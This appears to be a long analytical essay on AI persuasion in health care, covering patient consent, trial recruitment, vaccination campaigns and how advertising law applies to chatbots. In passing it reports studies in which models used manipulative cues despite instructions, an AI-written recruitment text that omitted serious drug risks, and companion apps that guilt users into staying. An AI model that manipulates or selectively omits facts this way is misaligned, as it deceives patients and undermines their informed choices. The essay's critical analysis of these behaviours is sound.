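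Abernethy is writing about human clinicians. He thinks they may influence patients only if they aim to help them choose by their own values, and never deceive or coerce them. A hospital whose AI system aims to keep every patient taking their tablets does not meet the first condition, because the hospital chose the outcome before it knew what the patient valued.

### What the patient has agreed to

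A surgeon can tell a patient what kinds of things she will do because she knows them. A language model composes each reply for the person it is talking to, and training may have taught it tactics that nobody chose. A hospital can't tell a patient about a tactic if it doesn't know the model uses it. In the Google DeepMind experiments, even a model told not to deceive anyone used manipulative cues in about one in eleven of its replies about public policy. A patient who had agreed to honest encouragement from such a system would sometimes have received manipulative cues instead.

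The hospital can reduce this problem by asking the man to agree to limits. He might let the caller remind him why he takes the tablet, tell him how other patients have coped, and suggest that he sleep on the decision. He might forbid it to mention his family or to ring more than once a day. He would not have consented to anything outside those limits, however well it worked. But the limits protect him only if the hospital tests the system before using it and reads enough transcripts afterwards to know whether it keeps to them. Without those checks, patients cannot learn how the system will influence them.

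### Who asks, and how the patient can stop

Abernethy requires the doctor to offer the choice neutrally, without recommending an answer or presenting one as the default. The doctor must also make clear that neither answer will affect the patient's care, and must disclose any conflict of interest. A hospital's conflict might be financial. In the United States, for example, Medicare pays hospitals less if too many of their heart-failure patients return within 30 days.

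Patients may not answer freely even when the question is neutral. They may defer to a doctor's authority, or say yes because they want to seem like good patients and fear worse care if they refuse. Abernethy replies that neutrality and honest information make this less likely, and that deference does not normally invalidate consent. Someone who has an operation largely because a surgeon recommended it has still consented to it. He concedes that this might not hold if a clinician deliberately exploited a bias to get the patient to agree.

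An AI system that asks patients for permission to influence them could easily influence the answer. "Most patients like me to keep them on track, so I'll do that unless you object" appeals to what others do and makes agreement the default. Such wording could arise without anyone writing it, because training that rewards a model for keeping patients on their tablets could also favour whatever way of asking gets the most agreement. Instead, a nurse could ask a patient before he leaves hospital, or the hospital could use a form that the system cannot reword.

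People might also find it easier to refuse a machine than a doctor. *RESPECT*, a paper on a conversational system for informed consent, suggests that such systems could help people who tend to give in to social pressure, defer to authority or want to look like model participants. This is plausible, but users of companion apps have felt obliged to be polite to a program that was trying to stop them leaving.

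Asking for consent also has drawbacks. *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, which examines language models in medical consent, warns that deciding whether and how to use such a system gives patients one more thing to think about, and that they may click through it as they do with terms and conditions. A tired man who accepts a page of "communication preferences" as he leaves hospital has not given meaningful consent.

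Patients may also agree to persuasion and then dislike how it feels. Abernethy wants them to be able to change their minds at any time, and wants clinicians to encourage them to speak up because many find it hard. Speaking up is even harder for someone attached to the system. A widower who looks forward to a nightly call may put up with its persuasion for fear of losing the company. The hospital could let him turn off the persuasion and keep the calls, and it could have his permission expire every month unless he renews it with a person. If he has dementia and no longer remembers giving permission, he won't know he can withdraw it, so the hospital should not rely on it.

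### An experiment on ignoring consent

Gerver and colleagues tested what happens when people who refuse to be nudged are nudged anyway. They explained nudging to 1,518 people in the United Kingdom, using examples such as automatic registration as an organ donor, and asked whether they consented to being nudged towards a choice that would improve welfare. About 71% agreed and 29% refused. The researchers then let all participants, regardless of their answers, give up to £10 of extra winnings to a charity, with £2 marked as the default. Afterwards, they told participants whether the nudge had respected their answer.

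Consent made little difference to how much people donated. Those who had agreed gave £4.50 on average and those who had refused gave £4.10, a gap that could be due to chance. Of those who had agreed, 68% chose the default amount, as did 66% of those who had refused. After learning what the researchers had done, only 6% of those who had agreed and 7% of those who had refused wanted to change their donation.

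Their feelings differed more. On scales from 0 to 10, people who had refused reported 1.3 points more resentment of the nudge, 0.85 points less approval of it, and 1.55 points less happiness. They also regretted their donation 0.26 points more, but that difference held up in only one of the two main analyses.

The paper's title claims that nudging against consent is effective, but the experiment cannot establish this. Everyone saw the default, so there is no way to tell what people would have given without it. The researchers also never respected a refusal. The people who refused were already less trusting, and might have disliked the nudge even if nobody had asked for their consent. Their resentment is still informative, because most of them did not want their money back. They seem to have minded how the researchers treated them more than how much they gave.

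A marked box on a donation page is also much simpler than a system that argues with a patient. But if roughly 29% of patients would refuse persuasion when asked, a hospital that assumes all patients welcome it is wrong about a large minority.

### Choosing a style of decision-making

A patient may want some kinds of help and not others, so "May we persuade you?" is too crude a question. Abernethy proposes that doctors first ask whether the patient wants only information or wants the doctor to take a larger part in the decision. Patients who want more can then say who should lead the discussion, whether the doctor may question their view of which treatment suits their values, whether the doctor may question the values themselves, and whether they want a recommendation. A dying woman might ask for a recommendation but not want anyone to challenge her religious beliefs.

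Abernethy limits his defence to high-stakes end-of-life decisions in which no option is medically better than the others. The doctor must know the patient well, have the patient's trust, and have the skill and time to do this properly. An AI system has plenty of time, but the hospital's caller has known the man with heart failure for five days at most. Abernethy argues only that offering the choice would not wrong such patients, and leaves open whether doctors should offer it.

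In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Oxford researchers Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) suggest that a language model could make the offer practical by letting patients choose between four styles that Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described in 1992. To show that this was possible, they had GPT-4 write a conversation in each style about a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5-centimetre breast tumour.

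| Style | What the clinician does | What the doctor did in GPT-4's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Judges what is best for the patient and steers her towards it | Recommended removing the whole breast (mastectomy) and urged her not to delay |
| Informative | Supplies the facts and leaves the choice to her | Set out surgery, radiation, hormone treatment and chemotherapy, with their drawbacks |
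| Interpretive | Helps her work out what she values and which option fits | Learned that she wanted to keep working and be there for her children, and planned to avoid chemotherapy if possible |
| Deliberative | Discusses which values are worth pursuing, and may try to persuade her | Suggested removing only the tumour (lumpectomy), followed by radiation and hormone treatment |

Zohny and colleagues present these conversations as evidence that GPT-4 can adapt how it communicates, but the recommended operation changed with the style. The paternalistic doctor recommended a mastectomy as the best protection for her future, although long-term trials have found similar survival after lumpectomy with radiation. A woman who picked that style because she wanted someone else to decide would not know that she might also be picking the larger operation. Her choice of style is informed only if she knows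 how it may affect the advice. A developer could check for this effect by giving each version the same patient's details many times and comparing the recommendations.

These were single examples from an old model, and GPT-4 wrote both the patient's and the doctor's lines. No one has tested whether the styles help real patients. Zohny and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model told to persuade, as in the deliberative style, would present the facts selectively.

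A patient can reasonably choose a paternalistic style of care. If she says "just tell me what to do", a doctor who does so is respecting her autonomy, as long as she can take the decision back. Paternalism is more worrying when nobody chose it. Zohny and colleagues mention a criticism of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how far they extended life rather than by quality of life. A patient who would give up some months of life for fewer side effects would get a ranking based on someone else's priorities, without being told that it involved a value judgement.

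Patients may also pick the style that suits their existing habits. A confident man might choose plain information, which would leave his false belief about a drug unchallenged, and a hesitant one might choose firm guidance and never learn to question it. Patients now meet a mixture of styles because they see different doctors. Zohny and colleagues accept that this variety may protect patients, but doubt that it is fair to make them adapt to whichever doctor they get. They suggest, among other things, a "devil's advocate" that argues against the patient's first preference, which some people might tolerate better from a machine.

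### Recruiting patients to a clinical trial

A phase I cancer trial tests a new treatment for safety and dose, sometimes for the first time in humans. Participants may benefit, but the main purpose is to learn something that could help later patients. A recruiter usually can't say with much confidence that joining is for the patient's own good, as a hospital can when it urges a man to take his diuretic. A drug company may also be paying for the trial.

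TU Braunschweig's *New paper* (2026) describes a case study by Rudra and colleagues, who had ChatGPT-5 write three consent texts for a trial like this. One prompt was standard, one asked for strict neutrality, and one asked for subtle encouragement to enrol. The encouraging text emphasised intensive monitoring and the value of contributing to science, but left out serious risks that the other two disclosed. These included bleeding and QT prolongation, a change in the heart's electrical activity that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. A reader who never hears about the bleeding is missing a fact she needs, so the university's summary is too mild when it presents this as an example of how much can change without altering any facts.

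Consent to being persuaded can cover an AI system's tone and arguments, but it does not permit the system to withhold information that a patient needs for a later decision. Suppose a patient agrees that the system may encourage her to join a clinical trial. If the system then gives her an incomplete list of the risks, her consent to the trial is not informed.

Rudra and colleagues would make neutrality the default and prohibit instructions aimed at recruitment. They would also define in advance which kinds of intervention are allowed, have independent reviewers examine how developers tune the models, and have ethics committees keep records of the instructions and the resulting texts.

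Other researchers have already used the kind of instructions they would prohibit. In *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting*, Chuan, Tang and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to answer 11 common questions about clinical trials empathetically and in simple language, with the goal of encouraging people to take part. They showed 440 Americans either these answers or the originals from hospitals and health organisations. About 16% of those who read GPT-4o's answers and 18% of those who read the originals went from "no" or "don't know" to "yes" about joining a trial, which is no real difference.

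Some groups came to view trials more favourably after reading the GPT-4o version, including Black participants, people over 65 and people who feared unknown side effects. Chuan and colleagues find this promising, because trials often include too few people from such groups. But only 21 participants were over 65, and the new answers were written at about a seventh-grade reading level instead of an eleventh-grade one, so clearer writing may explain the change. Recruiters who want more older people in trials could therefore try a clear, neutral text before an encouraging one. Fear of unknown side effects is reasonable in someone considering an experimental drug, and a text should reduce it only by giving them more information.

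Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, suggest a rule of thumb that is less strict than neutrality. An AI system that seeks consent to research should be no more and no less persuasive than the people who do so now. This would be hard to apply, since most of those conversations aren't recorded and enrolment depends on much besides persuasion. It would also carry over whatever is wrong with current practice, and a slant built into a widely used system would affect many more people than one recruiter's slant does.

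One clear advantage of an AI system is that it can leave a transcript of every conversation. *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* argues that influencing potential participants can be acceptable if researchers look for such influences in their recruitment methods and disclose them to the ethics committee, but it concedes that neither researchers nor committees are well equipped to do this yet. With transcripts, a committee could at least see what people were told. It would have reason to check even if nobody meant to recruit too aggressively, because omission is among the main ways large language models fail, according to Bierer, Baker and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Models in Informed Consent*.

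Allen and colleagues would also let people choose whether to go through the consent process with a researcher, an AI system or both. That is safer than asking them to accept persuasion in advance, because someone who doubts what the system told them can ask a person.

### A young patient who refuses

*AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* (Allen, Earp and Wilkinson, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient, Emily, an 11-year-old gymnast whose spine is still curving after two years in a brace. Her surgeons recommend an operation to fuse part of it. Her father agrees, her mother wants to continue with the brace, and Emily is afraid of losing her flexibility. In the story, she agrees to surgery after several weeks of asking a hospital chatbot questions and talking to her doctors, but she might instead have refused.

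Persuading Emily is easier to justify than persuading an adult. She may not yet be able to weigh a stiff back at 12 against a deformed one at 40, and her parents or a court could authorise the operation without her agreement. Helping her understand why she needs surgery may be more respectful than overruling her.

It doesn't follow that a chatbot should do the persuading. Allen and colleagues note that younger children tend to treat such systems as human and may not recognise an attempt to persuade them. Emily's parents can permit her to use the chatbot, but that isn't the same as Emily agreeing to let it change her mind. A chatbot can also raise the subject every evening, whereas a doctor's appointment ends. Allen and colleagues think repeated prompting after a young person has decided would probably be coercion, but they define coercion as involving threats or force, so wearing her down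 is closer to manipulation. Either way, she might agree only because she is tired of being asked.

They would have the system explain the treatment without pressure, record why a patient refuses, and alert a clinician to signs of distress. This would probably also serve Emily better than a chatbot designed to get her to agree, which would treat gymnastics as an obstacle. If the system passes her worry on, her surgeon can tell her which movements she is likely to lose and whether she could safely finish the season first.

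### An adult who has already said no

For adults, Allen and colleagues distinguish persuasion before a decision from pressure to reconsider it afterwards. Doctors may argue for a treatment while a patient is deciding. Once a competent adult has made an informed decision, doctors do not usually urge them to reconsider unless the patient raises the subject or circumstances change.

The man with heart failure hasn't yet made an informed refusal, because nobody has told him he could take the dose earlier. The system may therefore still argue for the tablet. If he talks to a nurse and still refuses, the system should record his decision, tell him which symptoms need urgent attention and drop the subject. It could raise the tablet again if he reported swollen legs, because that would be a new fact, but not merely because time had passed.

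Nancy Schoenborn, a physician quoted by Kusterbeck, has wondered after a bad outcome whether she should have tried harder to persuade the patient. She and her colleagues asked 20 older women in the Baltimore area whether doctors should persuade patients to stop having mammograms or to leave home after repeated falls. The women's views were mixed, but they were more willing to accept persuasion when the danger was serious. They were also more open to hearing about other patients' experiences, and they rejected guilt trips and scare tactics. The sample is too small and local to represent patients in general, but the women's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable methods would suit the heart-failure call well.

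Earlier permission complicates the case. Suppose the man had told the nurse before he left hospital, "I know what I'm like. If I try to stop, talk me out of it." The caller would then have good reason to remind him of that request and why he made it. But if he is competent and replies that he has changed his mind, he has withdrawn the permission. Otherwise the hospital would be using a choice he made last week to override the one he is making now, after a week of getting up three times a night.

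### Preparing patients to decide

Many of these problems disappear if the system is not designed to bring about a particular decision. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested a Google system that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. It asks why they are going, explains what is likely to happen, answers general health questions, suggests what to raise with the clinician and writes a summary, but it does not recommend a treatment.

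The study covered 866 conversations with 802 American adults. Some used this system, while others used a chatbot running on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with few instructions about preparing people for a visit. In a survey afterwards, 73.8% of those who used the preparation system felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the ordinary chatbot. More of them were also confident that they knew what to ask (81.4% against 67.1%). Clinicians who did not know which system each session came from judged 67.2% of the preparation system's sessions comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the ordinary chatbot's, and found no significant difference in safety.

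Patients could not reliably tell how well the conversations had prepared them, since their ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. Only 460 of the conversations led to a survey response. Two weeks later, 59 respondents had seen a clinician, too few to show whether either system had helped at the appointment. The study did not measure anyone's health, and it was funded by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

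A system like this still influences people, because a patient is less likely to ask a question that isn't on the list. But it doesn't push them towards one answer, and the patient takes the list to someone who can add to it. With this help, the man with heart failure might arrive at his next appointment ready to ask, "Could I take this in the morning?", without needing to permit anyone to change his mind.

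### Persuading the public

A vaccination campaign can't work this way, because its purpose is to get people vaccinated. Its organizers also can't easily ask for consent. A poster in a railway station reaches everyone who walks past, including those who would have refused to look at it.

Some writers apply different standards to patients and the public. In ACRP's *‘Nudges,’ Complexity, and Private Information Factor into Informed Consent’s Evolution* (2022), the law professor Maxwell Mehlman questions using nudges to recruit individuals for research and suggests that nudges are better suited to the public. Ploug and Holm similarly argue in *Doctors, Patients, and Nudging in the Clinical Context* that nudging and informed consent are valuable in different areas.

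AI makes that division less clear. Suppose a health ministry wants more children vaccinated against measles. It puts up posters, texts parents messages that a language model has tailored to them, and offers a chatbot. The ministry cannot ask permission to show someone a poster, but it can easily have the chatbot ask a parent, "Would you like the facts, or shall I also make the case for vaccination?" It has no good reason not to ask when asking is that easy. When it uses posters and text messages, it needs a substitute for consent.

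Openness about the method is the obvious candidate. Thaler and Sunstein propose that governments use only methods they would be willing to defend in public. The ministry could publish its tactics so that journalists and doctors could object to them. *Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges* (Shang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 works and treats transparency as one of the main conditions for an acceptable nudge. Openness probably wouldn't ruin the campaign, since Gerver and colleagues cite several experiments in which nudges still worked when people knew about them.

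That same finding also limits the protection openness offers. If people respond to a nudge much as before when they know about it, knowing gives them little control. Openness is also harder to achieve with AI. Everyone sees the same poster, so anyone can complain about it, but a parent who receives a tailored message does not know what her neighbour received. The ministry would have to publish the model's instructions, the personal details it uses and a large random sample of messages. Even then, it would be telling people what it was doing without asking for their consent.

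Authorisation by an accountable body partly makes up for the lack of individual consent. If an elected parliament approves the goal of vaccinating more children, voters can remove the people responsible. But approving that goal does not approve every way of reaching it, such as messages that exploit a mother's grief over a miscarriage. Parliament would have to approve the methods too, and an independent group would have to check that the ministry kept to them. Shang and colleagues recommend independent oversight, tests of whether the influence is proportionate to its aim, and expiry dates for the strongest defaults. Even with these safeguards, a parent who voted against the policy has not consented to it.

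**An easy way to opt out** is the only one of these substitutes that gives each person some control. It has to let parents stop the messages as well as refuse the vaccine, because a parent who can only refuse is still under pressure. A single reply should end the messages, and the ministry should not respond with a last appeal, as some companion apps do when a user says goodbye. However, people can opt out only after the influence has begun, and they cannot unread a frightening message. The people who most need to opt out may also be the least likely to find out how.

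The three substitutes for individual consent work better together than separately, but a campaign could have all of them and still be manipulative. The ministry could announce that it was going to use guilt, win a vote for it and let people unsubscribe, but guilt would still not be a reason to vaccinate. The substitutes can make open, truthful persuasion of the public legitimate, but they do not excuse methods that bypass people's reasoning.

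### Whether saving lives justifies stronger methods

These restrictions could lead to deaths. Andrew Shattock and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that vaccination had saved 154 million lives over fifty years. Suppose an honest campaign persuades 2% of a million undecided people, while one that also uses guilt persuades 3%. If one death is prevented for every 5,000 people vaccinated, the honest campaign saves four lives and the other saves six. An official who chose the honest campaign would have to accept two more deaths, and a critic might say this was only for the sake of politeness. Using guilt would not be merely paternalistic either, because measles vaccination also protects babies who are too young to have it.

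This argument is serious, but it depends on manipulation working better than honest persuasion. There is little evidence that it does for vaccination, and in one trial described earlier, a government leaflet did at least as well as a persuasive chatbot. The argument also leaves out what happens after the first campaign. If the public discovered the guilt tactics and vaccination later fell by one percentage point among ten million people, 100,000 fewer people would be protected and 20 more would die.

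A further objection is that the same tool can serve any goal. In 2024 Reuters reported that the US military had secretly used fake social media accounts during the COVID-19 pandemic to discourage people in the Philippines from taking a Chinese vaccine. Officials of an elected government ran this campaign. Someone who trusts the current health ministry with a covert system for changing parents' minds also has to trust whoever controls that system next.

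Supporters of stronger persuasion can answer that leaflets and posters can also serve any goal, and nobody wants to ban those. But a campaign that relies on accurate reasons is limited by how many it can find, and there are fewer good reasons for a bad cause. Appeals to guilt and fear don't have this limit. In practice, the limit only holds if someone checks the claims, because people in the political experiments were persuaded about as easily by false statements as by accurate ones.

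It is also easy to change the goal of an AI campaign. A ministry that wanted to switch from promoting vaccination to opposing it would have to print new posters, and everyone would see them. It could redirect a chatbot by changing a few lines of hidden instructions, and would keep the personal details and trust that parents had given it for the original purpose. A parliament that approves the measles campaign could therefore require a new vote for any new goal, publication of every change to the instructions, and deletion of the parents' details when the campaign ends.

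## How the rules of advertising compare

A company doesn't need parliament's approval to try to persuade people to buy its sleep aids, but it must follow advertising law, most of which lawmakers wrote for print, broadcasting and websites. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against most advertisers, including makers of supplements and non-prescription medicines, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees advertising for prescription drugs. In the European Union, the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers selling to consumers in general, and a 2001 directive adds stricter rules for medicines.

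Suppose a woman tells a chatbot at three in the morning that she has hardly slept for a month. It replies that this sounds exhausting and asks what has been keeping her awake. After ten minutes of sympathetic replies, it suggests a herbal sleep supplement whose manufacturer has paid for the suggestion.

### Which chatbots carry advertising

Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, checked the companies' own help and news pages in early December 2026:

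| Service | Advertising |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers on the Free and Go plans, in 89 countries |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 |
| Google AI Mode and AI Overviews | Ads in Search, and inside the AI answer itself in 12 countries, none of them in the EU |
| Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Alexa+ | Sponsored products and prompts |
| Meta AI | No ads in the chat, but in most countries chats help select the ads on Facebook and Instagram |
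| Gemini app, Claude, Perplexity | None |

OpenAI's limits on health advertising have loosened. In February 2026, when OpenAI began testing ads, its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* promised none near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April the company stopped blocking ads by default in conversations that involve medical advice. The November version of its *Ad policies* (2026) still keeps ads out of conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, and out of conversations about serious mental distress, loneliness or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. An ad could therefore appear with a question about how to sleep on a night flight. One probably shouldn't appear in the woman's conversation, but that depends on whether software classifies a month of bad nights as a sensitive condition.

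OpenAI also limits who can advertise. In the United States, it may approve certain health advertisers case by case, including sellers of supplements, medical tests and health insurance, but its list doesn't include prescription drugs. Outside the country, it generally prohibits health advertising. Government bodies can't advertise at all, even with public service announcements, so ChatGPT could carry a supplement company's ad but not a health ministry's measles campaign.

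In July 2026 SE Ranking, a firm that sells ad tracking, found ads on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tried in ChatGPT. As Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* points out, this doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules, because the prompts were commercial queries, not personal health conversations.

Meta announced in 2025 that it would not use conversations about health to choose ads. In February 2026, Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of advertising. It argued that if a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant funded by ads has a reason to look for something to sell them as well as for the cause. Anthropic earns its money in other ways, so the pledge is also marketing, but the conflict of interest it describes is real.

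### Advertising must be recognisable

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 2015, an ad is deceptive if it misleads people about its commercial nature, even when every claim about the product is true. The FTC's endorsement guides, revised in 2023, similarly say that endorsers must disclose any connection to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. The disclosure has to be hard to miss. The EU directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes paid promotion disguised as editorial content and undisclosed paid placement in search results.

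Hidden advertising wrongs people by denying them the chance to take the seller's self-interest into account. The woman thinks the chatbot picked the supplement because of what she told it, and she would probably reconsider if she knew about the payment. The rule fits her case well. FTC staff wrote in 2023 that people should know if an AI system is steering them to a product because of a commercial relationship.

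The rule is harder to follow in a conversation. A notice in the terms of service would be useless to her, and a voice chatbot would have to say the disclosure aloud. If she asks the next evening what that supplement was called, the chatbot may repeat the name without the disclosure.

OpenAI avoids some of this by keeping the ad out of the reply. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads appear below the response, advertisers cannot alter what the model writes, and the model can't see the ad unless the user chooses to share it. Zoltan notes that nobody outside OpenAI can verify that ads leave the answers unchanged. A label naming the sponsor also doesn't remove the effect of ten minutes of sympathetic conversation just before the ad.

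### Claims must be true and backed by evidence

An advertiser in the United States must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. For health claims, the FTC generally expects randomised controlled trials in people. The EU directive lets authorities require traders to produce evidence for their claims. These rules protect buyers who, like the woman, can't test a product themselves. If she sleeps better on Thursday, she won't know whether the supplement worked or she was exhausted.

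The rule assumes that somebody decided what to claim. A copywriter drafts a sentence, and a lawyer asks for the trial that supports it. The chatbot composes its sentence while talking to her, and nobody at the supplement company may ever have seen it. American law lets the company claim that a supplement supports restful sleep, but not that it treats insomnia, because that claim would make the supplement an unapproved drug. If she uses the word "insomnia" and the model repeats it in its recommendation, the claim may no longer be lawful.

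The company can still be liable, because deception under section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't require intent and the endorsement guides make advertisers liable for unsupported statements that endorsers make for them. A company that pays for a chatbot to recommend its product has good reason to insist on a short list of approved claims. It should also forbid the model to write that a supplement "helped me too", since some companion models generate claims of personal experience and an FTC rule has prohibited testimonials from people who don't exist since 2024.

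### The overall impression counts

The FTC judges an ad by the overall impression it leaves on a reasonable consumer, not by each sentence separately. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company had sent people cheques for a few dollars, and cashing one signed the recipient up for paid internet access. The terms were printed on the back, but a federal appeals court still found the mailing deceptive because people reasonably took the cheque for a refund or rebate. The EU directive likewise covers presentations that deceive even if the information in them is correct.

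This rule deals better than any other advertising rule with the selection of facts, which tests for false statements miss. If everything the chatbot wrote about the supplement was accurate but it never mentioned that a month of sleeplessness can have a medical cause, a regulator could still argue that the woman reasonably took the recommendation to mean that a supplement was the right next step. Naheed Ali, a physician quoted by Tanatarova, gives a similar example. Someone who asks which supplements help with constant tiredness will probably get a neat list, but may not be prompted to consider conditions that need assessment "rather than a shopping basket", such as thyroid problems, sleep apnoea or depression.

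It is less clear that warmth counts as part of the impression. The FTC's test requires a misleading representation, omission or practice that is likely to affect what the consumer does about a product. "You deserve some rest" makes no claim about a supplement. But the warmth might have persuaded her that the chatbot was on her side, and she might have bought the supplement because she believed that. Lawyers could argue this, but it would stretch a test that regulators have mostly applied to beliefs about products, prices and sellers.

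### Drug advertising must balance benefits and risks

If the sponsor were selling a prescription sleeping pill, stricter American rules would apply. An ad that makes claims for a prescription drug must truthfully summarize the drug's side effects, its effectiveness and who shouldn't take it, and must balance risks and benefits fairly. Zolpidem, for example, carries the FDA's most prominent warning because some people have walked or driven while not fully awake after taking it. A zolpidem ad that described only a good night's sleep would be misleading even if every statement in it were true.

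Since the late 1990s, drug advertisers on television and radio have been able to state only the major risks and refer people elsewhere, such as to a website, for the rest. A rule that took full effect in November 2024 requires them to present the major risks clearly and neutrally, and television ads must do so in speech and text at the same time. In September 2025 the FDA announced that it would write a new rule to end the option of referring people elsewhere. It also said it was sending about 100 cease-and-desist letters over deceptive ads and thousands of other warning letters.

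Balancing benefits and risks could work better in a conversation than on television. A chatbot has no thirty-second limit and can ask the woman whether she drinks or takes opioids, either of which makes a sleeping pill more dangerous. But a chatbot that tends to agree and reassure may undo that balance later. If it lists the risks properly and she replies that sleep-driving scares her, it may tell her not to worry. A regulator who read only the message listing the risks would miss the problem.

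The statute also limits the rule to a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that praises a pill without any arrangement with them. It doesn't cover supplements either. The seller of the herbal product must not mislead her, but has no general duty to give the risks as much attention as the benefits. The hospital's caller, which left out the risk of falling at night when it praised a man's diuretic, would not be advertising in the ordinary sense, so the rule's principle fits his case better than its legal scope does.

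### Some audiences need extra protection

When an ad targets a particular group, the FTC asks how it would affect a reasonable member of that group. Its 1983 policy statement on deception gives the example of terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. The EU directive protects groups made vulnerable by age, infirmity or credulity, if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. Authorities judging whether a practice is aggressive must also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

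A woman may have just told a chatbot that she was widowed last week, which a billboard company can't know about a passer-by. The EU provision on misfortune fits this situation well. A company might reply that only its software processed her message and that no employee knew. If courts accepted that, companies could escape the rule by automating their sales conversations, so courts would do better to treat what the system records as known to the company.

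Protecting her also requires software that can detect when she is vulnerable. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, partly by estimating age from behaviour. It also has to assess conversations for grief and loneliness to keep ads out of them. The same assessment would help an advertiser find lonely people. The rule should therefore limit how the company may use the assessment as well as where ads appear.

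### Some advertising is banned

The EU bans advertising prescription medicines to the public, except in vaccination campaigns approved by the authorities. The United States and New Zealand are unusual in allowing it. A ban makes sense if patients can't judge a drug well enough even when its advertising is balanced, or if their requests put pressure on doctors. In the EU, a manufacturer could not pay the chatbot to recommend a prescription sleeping pill, however honest the label. Even for medicines sold without prescription, an ad must not suggest that seeing a doctor is unnecessary, for instance by offering a diagnosis. A chatbot that diagnosed the woman with "stress-related insomnia" and then recommended a sponsored medicine could easily break that rule.

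Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice help show how far the ban reaches. In *Damgaard* (2009), a Danish journalist had promoted a rosehip powder online and denied any link with its maker. The court held that information from an independent third party can still be advertising. In *MSD v Merckle* (2011), it held that a company may put a medicine's official leaflet online, unchanged, for people who go looking for it. A chatbot that gives a user the leaflet for a pill she asks about is close to *MSD*, while one that talks her into asking for the pill is closer to *Damgaard*, even if nobody paid for it. However, the law requires that a message be designed to promote the medicine, and it is hard to say whether a generated reply is designed to do that.

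### Private conversations with no fixed copy

These rules mostly rely on other people seeing the ad. Rivals complain about a false television commercial, journalists write about it, and drug companies must send the FDA copies of their promotional material when they first use it. Nobody else sees the woman's conversation, just as nobody else sees the health ministry's tailored messages. A regulator could approve the model's instructions, but not the millions of replies that follow.

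Testing can replace some of this scrutiny. If a chatbot makes an undisclosed recommendation in a proportion p of conversations, the chance that n test conversations catch at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model makes such a recommendation in one conversation in 500, an inspector would need about 1,500 test conversations for a 95% chance of finding one, which is feasible. But if the model makes such recommendations only to people who have confided in it for weeks, tests on 1,500 new accounts may find none. Inspectors would also need real transcripts, which contain confidences that privacy law protects.

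OpenAI doesn't give advertisers the chats, but they can still benefit from them. OpenAI's page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, says they can supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which their product is relevant. They then bid in an auction, where the suggested bid is $3–5 per click. Advertisers can also send information to OpenAI by putting its measurement software on their own websites. In a test of American telehealth sites, Zoltan's publication found that this software sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction.

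### Advice, and influence without a sponsor

People generally know that an advertiser wants to sell them something. But the woman came for advice, and the chatbot had been advising her for ten minutes before it mentioned a product. The chatbot may be more like a doctor paid by a drug company, and clinicians have stricter legal duties than advertisers. Advertising rules would let it put the sponsor's supplement first if it did so openly and truthfully. An adviser who cared about her would start with what was most likely to help, which might be free.

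The comparison fails more completely when there is no sponsor. Suppose the chatbot doesn't sell her anything, but it flatters her, keeps her talking until five, and discourages her from ringing her sister. The company gains a loyal user, but it has no advertiser to disclose and no product claim to support.

Consumer law offers some protection here. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, continuing to use an online service counts as a decision that unfair practices can distort. In the United States, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. But under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, emotional harm ordinarily doesn't make a practice unfair, while unwarranted risks to health and safety may. A companion app that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye therefore probably wouldn't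 count as unfair, though one that talked the user out of treatment might. OpenAI promises on its help page that it does not "optimize for time spent", and the FTC could treat that promise as deceptive if it were false.

### Whether existing deception law is enough

Some lawyers and companies argue that new rules are unnecessary, because deception law has no exemption for AI. It applied to radio and the internet without being rewritten, and a broad standard is harder to evade than a list of forbidden techniques. Deception law has already worked in health care. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised hospital patients' records, over the company's claim that the rate of critical errors was below 0.001%. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy.

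In October 2026, Iowa and seven other states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Iowa accuses the company of falsely claiming that ChatGPT was safe for people aged 13 and over (NewsRadio 1040 WHO, *Iowa, Seven Other States File Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The petition alleges that OpenAI failed to give proper warnings (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). Iowa also alleges that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and feigns compassion while preying on vulnerable people (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

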